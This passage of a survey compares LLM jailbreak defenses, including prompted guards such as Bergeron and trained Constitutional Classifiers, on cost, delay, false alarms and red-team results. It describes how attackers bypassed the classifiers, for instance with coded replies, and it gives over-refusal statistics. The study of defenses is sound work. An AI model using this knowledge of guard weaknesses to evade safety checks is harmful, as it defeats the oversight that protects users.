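The paper's example uses GPT-3.5, assumed to have 175 billion parameters, as the primary model and Mistral, with 7 billion, as the guard. The two guard calls add 2 × 7 / 175, or 8%, to the computing needed to run the primary model alone. The total increase is 33% for an adversarial prompt and 10% for a mundane one.

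The low figure assumes that the primary model is 25 times the size of the guard, but OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If it had 20 billion parameters, the same guard would add 72% to the computation for a mundane prompt. When the two models are the same size, as in four of the paper's six setups, the total computation is 3.25 times the original for an adversarial prompt and 3.02 times for a mundane one.

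A Llama 2 guard stopped more attacks on GPT-3.5 than a Mistral guard did, but it flags so much that the primary model might have to write nearly every answer twice.

### Tokens and waiting time

The formula assumes that every call to a model takes the same amount of computation, but the amount depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Suppose a user asks a 20-token question and gets a 200-token answer. The guard reads its own instruction twice, say 400 tokens each time, along with the question and the answer, and writes two critiques of 60 tokens each. In total, the guard processes 1,140 tokens, compared with 220 for the primary model. If the two models are the same size, the exchange takes about six times as much computation as it would without the guard, while the formula gives three times.

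An operator can avoid much of this computation by storing and reusing the model's processing of the fixed instruction, which is possible because the instruction comes before the text to be checked. The guard then uses 340 tokens, and the total computation is about two and a half times the original. Alarms add more because the critique lengthens the prompt and a rewrite means reading and writing the whole answer again.

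The wait may bother users more than the cost. Chatbots usually display an answer word by word as the model writes it, but Bergeron can't release anything until the guard has read the complete reply. If both models write 50 tokens a second, the user in this example sees nothing for more than six seconds, while an unguarded model would start almost at once. For a 2,000-token answer, the wait is about 42 seconds. Bergeron doesn't check rewritten answers, so only those could appear word by word. The Bergeron paper's discussion of running time gives call counts and the computing estimate, but no times in seconds.

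Long conversations would give the guard more text to process. The test program in Project Bergeron handles each prompt without earlier messages. A real chatbot would have to show the guard the conversation so far, or an attacker could spread a harmful request over several messages.

Xu and colleagues call Bergeron promising but object that its reliance on language models and fixed instructions makes it expensive to run and less reliable. They give no cost measurements, though they rank defenses that query the model with many altered prompts, such as SmoothLLM and RA-LLM, as more expensive than those with a helper model. The objection about expense is fair when the two models are the same size, but much weaker when a small model guards a very large one. The objection about fixed instructions has better support, since the same instruction worked so differently with Mistral and Llama 2. An operator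 who changes the secondary model would have to measure its false alarms again.

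## Comparison with trained classifiers

Bergeron's guard is a prompted judge, an ordinary language model that works from written instructions alone. The main alternative is a trained classifier, which learns from labeled examples to score text as safe or unsafe. The best-documented ones are the Constitutional Classifiers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which published them in January 2025 and a redesigned version a year later. The redesigned system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in it after about 1,700 hours, far more testing than Bergeron has had.

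However, no published test appears to have run both systems on the same prompts. Some studies have also found that a good general model with a simple instruction catches more misuse than specialized guards do.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer almost every question in a dangerous field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because a novice would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to build one. Bergeron's task is much broader, covering harms from weapons to insults.

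The team starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that describes both harmful and harmless content. For chemical weapons, the harmful content includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless content includes explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training then writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. The team expands this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in jailbreaks, and adds a large pool of ordinary text. The rules serve the same purpose as Bergeron's written instruction, but they take effect through the training examples. To cover a new threat, the team edits the rules and generates new data.

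One classifier reads the prompt. A second scores the reply after every token and stops it as soon as the score crosses a threshold, so the user can read the answer while the model is still writing it. Training minimizes this quantity:

loss = λ × L_next + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t)

Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's score after t tokens. L_BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. Summing it over all positions teaches the classifier to predict early how the reply will turn out. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from normal language, and λ sets its weight. During training, the team gradually replaces p_t with the highest score so far, because in use a single high score ends the reply.

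### Paying people to break it

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a first version, described the system's architecture to them, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions. Nine contained such answers to more than six, but the most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading, for example by getting very long answers that scored points for their length.

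This is strong evidence, but the classifiers in that test also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which would make a product unusable. The team then built a practical version with smaller classifiers and rules for chemical weapons only. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it needed 23.7% more computation. In automated tests it stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The paid attackers never tested this version, so their thousands of hours of attacks are evidence only about the earlier one, which refused far more traffic.

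In the automated tests, Sharma and colleagues also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, a rough stand-in for Bergeron's guard. In one variant, it reasoned before giving its verdict. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer real conversations and cost less, even though they were built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and used its own jailbreak dataset to set its classifiers' thresholds, so the trained classifiers had an advantage.

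### The 2026 redesign

The first reply classifier, like Bergeron's second check, read the reply without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this by having the model answer in coded language that looks innocent on its own. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Two attacks that disguised the text cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

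The redesign replaces the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with its prompt. Attackers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. A vulnerability is high-risk if it lets an attacker get useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. At the older rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. The evidence is stronger when the paper's three systems of this type are combined. They had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, and the older rate would give 19. However, the target questions and the rewards changed between rounds.

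Reading everything together increased the compute needed for the check by 50%, so the team split the work between two classifiers. The first uses little compute and screens all traffic, passing anything suspicious to a second that uses more. The first stage can raise many false alarms because they only trigger a second check.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the numbers that the protected model computes internally as it writes:

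score = σ(W · ψ + b)

ψ stands for the model's internal activity at the current token, W and b are weights learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already computed ψ. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. About 5.5% of traffic went on to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's verdict with that of a trained classifier.

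Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. It needs 3.5% as much computing as the older classifiers. If those still added about a quarter to the computing needed to run the model, the new system adds slightly less than 1%. In roughly 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

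The team acknowledges that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) also defeated systems that check both the prompt and the reply.

A low average refusal rate can hide a high one for particular users. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the biology classifiers of a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to separate harmless questions from dangerous ones more accurately. According to IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system downgraded 85% fewer biology exchanges as a result. The classifiers must have been bothering many biologists before the change. Specialized biology research and drug development remain restricted.

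A classifier also works only when it is switched on. Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

### Side by side with Bergeron

| | Bergeron | Constitutional Classifiers | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the guard's judgment | Written instruction | Training on synthetic examples | Training on synthetic examples |
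| Guard's output | Critique and verdict | Score | Score |
| After an alarm | Primary model receives advice | System blocks the exchange | System blocks the exchange |
| How the guard reads the reply | Alone | Alone | With the prompt |
| Added computing | About 10% to 200% on harmless prompts | 23.7% | Perhaps 1% |
| False alarms | 1% to 95% of exam questions, depending on the guard | 0.38 points more refusals in real conversations | At most 0.05% of real traffic |
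| Hardest test | Replayed jailbreaks | About 4,700 hours of paid attacks, on a stricter version | About 1,700 hours of attacks |

These figures come from different models, prompts and definitions of harm, so they can't be used to rank the systems precisely. A classifier that looks only for weapons is unlikely to flag an ordinary conversation, while Bergeron also has to check for fraud, drugs and rudeness. After an alarm, Bergeron may still give the user a good answer, but the classifiers block the answer. Direct comparisons of this kind are scarce. *BELLS-O* (2026) benchmarks 33 guards and general models, in response to earlier benchmarks that rarely compared the two and left out cost and delay.

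A trained classifier outputs a score, and an operator can raise the threshold for flagging until false alarms are tolerable. Bergeron has no threshold, so an operator whose guard flags 95% of exam questions can only rewrite the instruction or change the model. Bergeron's critique might also carry an attacker's words into the primary model's prompt, which a score can't do.

A person can read the guard's critique and see why it flagged the text. Bergeron is also far easier to set up than a probe. Anyone with access to two language models can build it in an afternoon, while a probe requires access to the protected model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial model don't have.

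### The case for prompted judges

Bergeron rests on a bet that a general model with good instructions would cope better with new attacks than a specialized one. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) offers decent evidence for this. It introduced BELLS, a benchmark with eleven categories of harm and three families of jailbreaks. General models asked only whether a prompt was harmful consistently did better than specialized commercial guards. The paper judges none of the five products tested good enough for high-stakes use. It recommends building guards on strong general models and cites Constitutional Classifiers as a promising example, because those are general models with further training. The paper's case is therefore more against weak, narrow guards than against training.

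McKenzie and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between two guards based on the same Google model, Gemma 2 9B. One was ShieldGemma, which Google had trained as a safety classifier. The other was plain Gemma 2 9B with a few examples in its prompt. With both set to refuse 15% of harmless requests, the prompted model did better overall, despite having no training for the task. Together with Anthropic's results, this suggests that the quality of a guard's training matters more than whether it was trained at all.

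Since June 2026, Anthropic has used a prompted judge alongside its other classifiers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each reply, the system appends a short instruction that prompts Claude to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it, and to give a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

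This method is close to Bergeron's conscience, except that the assessment helps Anthropic detect misuse and doesn't prompt a rewrite. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is fine for deciding what to review but would be high for blocking. The team says the method also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

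### Refusals and delay

A prompted judge can add little or no delay. In *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a second model checks the prompt while the first answers it, and the system holds back the answer until the check is finished. For a normal prompt, the guard usually only has to write "No", which takes less time than generating the answer. In three of four setups, over 95% of normal prompts had no delay. With GPT-4 in both roles, the average attack success rate fell to 5%.

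Bergeron could use only part of this approach. It could start an answer during the first check and discard it if that check finds a problem, but the second check would still have to wait for the full answer.

Wang and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B as the guard, using GPT-4's verdicts on about 39,000 prompts. It roughly matched the GPT-4 guard and cut the longest average delay under attack from 1.56 to 0.39 seconds. In their case, a prompted judge produced good training data for a cheaper classifier.

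SelfDefend did worse in outside tests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 defenses on six open models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. One test, XSTest, includes harmless questions that contain alarming words. The share of these questions refused outright rose from 5% without a defense to 17% with SelfDefend on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.4% to 81% on Mistral 7B. With Llama Guard, a trained classifier from Meta, the share on Mistral was only 0.8%.

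But Llama Guard also helped little there. Mistral accepted 28% of the unsafe XSTest prompts without a defense, 25.5% with Llama Guard and 1% with SelfDefend. Both defenses also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on health exam questions fell from 53% to 15% with Llama Guard and 14% with SelfDefend. Llama Guard was also among the most computationally demanding defenses because of its long prompt template, so using a trained guard doesn't necessarily save compute.

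Prompted judges did better in a test of 16 defenses by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026). With a prompted self-check called Self-Eval, one small model refused 4.4% of harmless XSTest questions and another refused 5.2%, compared with 2.4% and 8.0% without it. Self-Eval added less than a second to the response time. Meta's trained Prompt Guard stopped every attack but also refused every harmless question, much like Aegis in the tests by Xu and colleagues. That result probably reflects Prompt Guard's settings more than trained guards in general.

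Self-Eval was less effective against actual jailbreaks, where it reduced the average attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 34% to 18%. When the model worked as an agent, using tools over several steps, Self-Eval kept every final answer safe but became slow. In one test, the average time rose from 122 to 503 seconds. Unsafe intermediate plans also remained common, and a guard like Bergeron's, which reads only the prompt and the final text, would have the same problem.

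### How much of the work does the guard do?

When a guarded system refuses a request, the credit may belong to the guard or to the model's own safety training. *0%, 45%, or 99%* separates the two for guards that block. These put a fixed text in place of the model's reply, so a researcher can count how often that text appears and compare it with the model's own refusals:

guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

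The researchers sent the same harmful requests to two models behind a guard called WildGuard, in three setups that a table of results would have described identically. When the request was in an image, the guard received only a harmless placeholder and produced 0% of the refusals. It produced 41 to 45% when it received a disguised request exactly as the attacker had sent it, and 99% when it received the plain request behind the disguise, which no real guard could receive.

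This count doesn't work for Bergeron, because the primary model writes every refusal. If it declines a request after a critique, we can't tell from the text whether it would have declined without the critique.

Isolating the secondary model's effect would require an ablation, which means rerunning the same attacks with one component removed or replaced. Sharma and colleagues did this for their first classifiers, using a sample of prompts from the bounty program. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.
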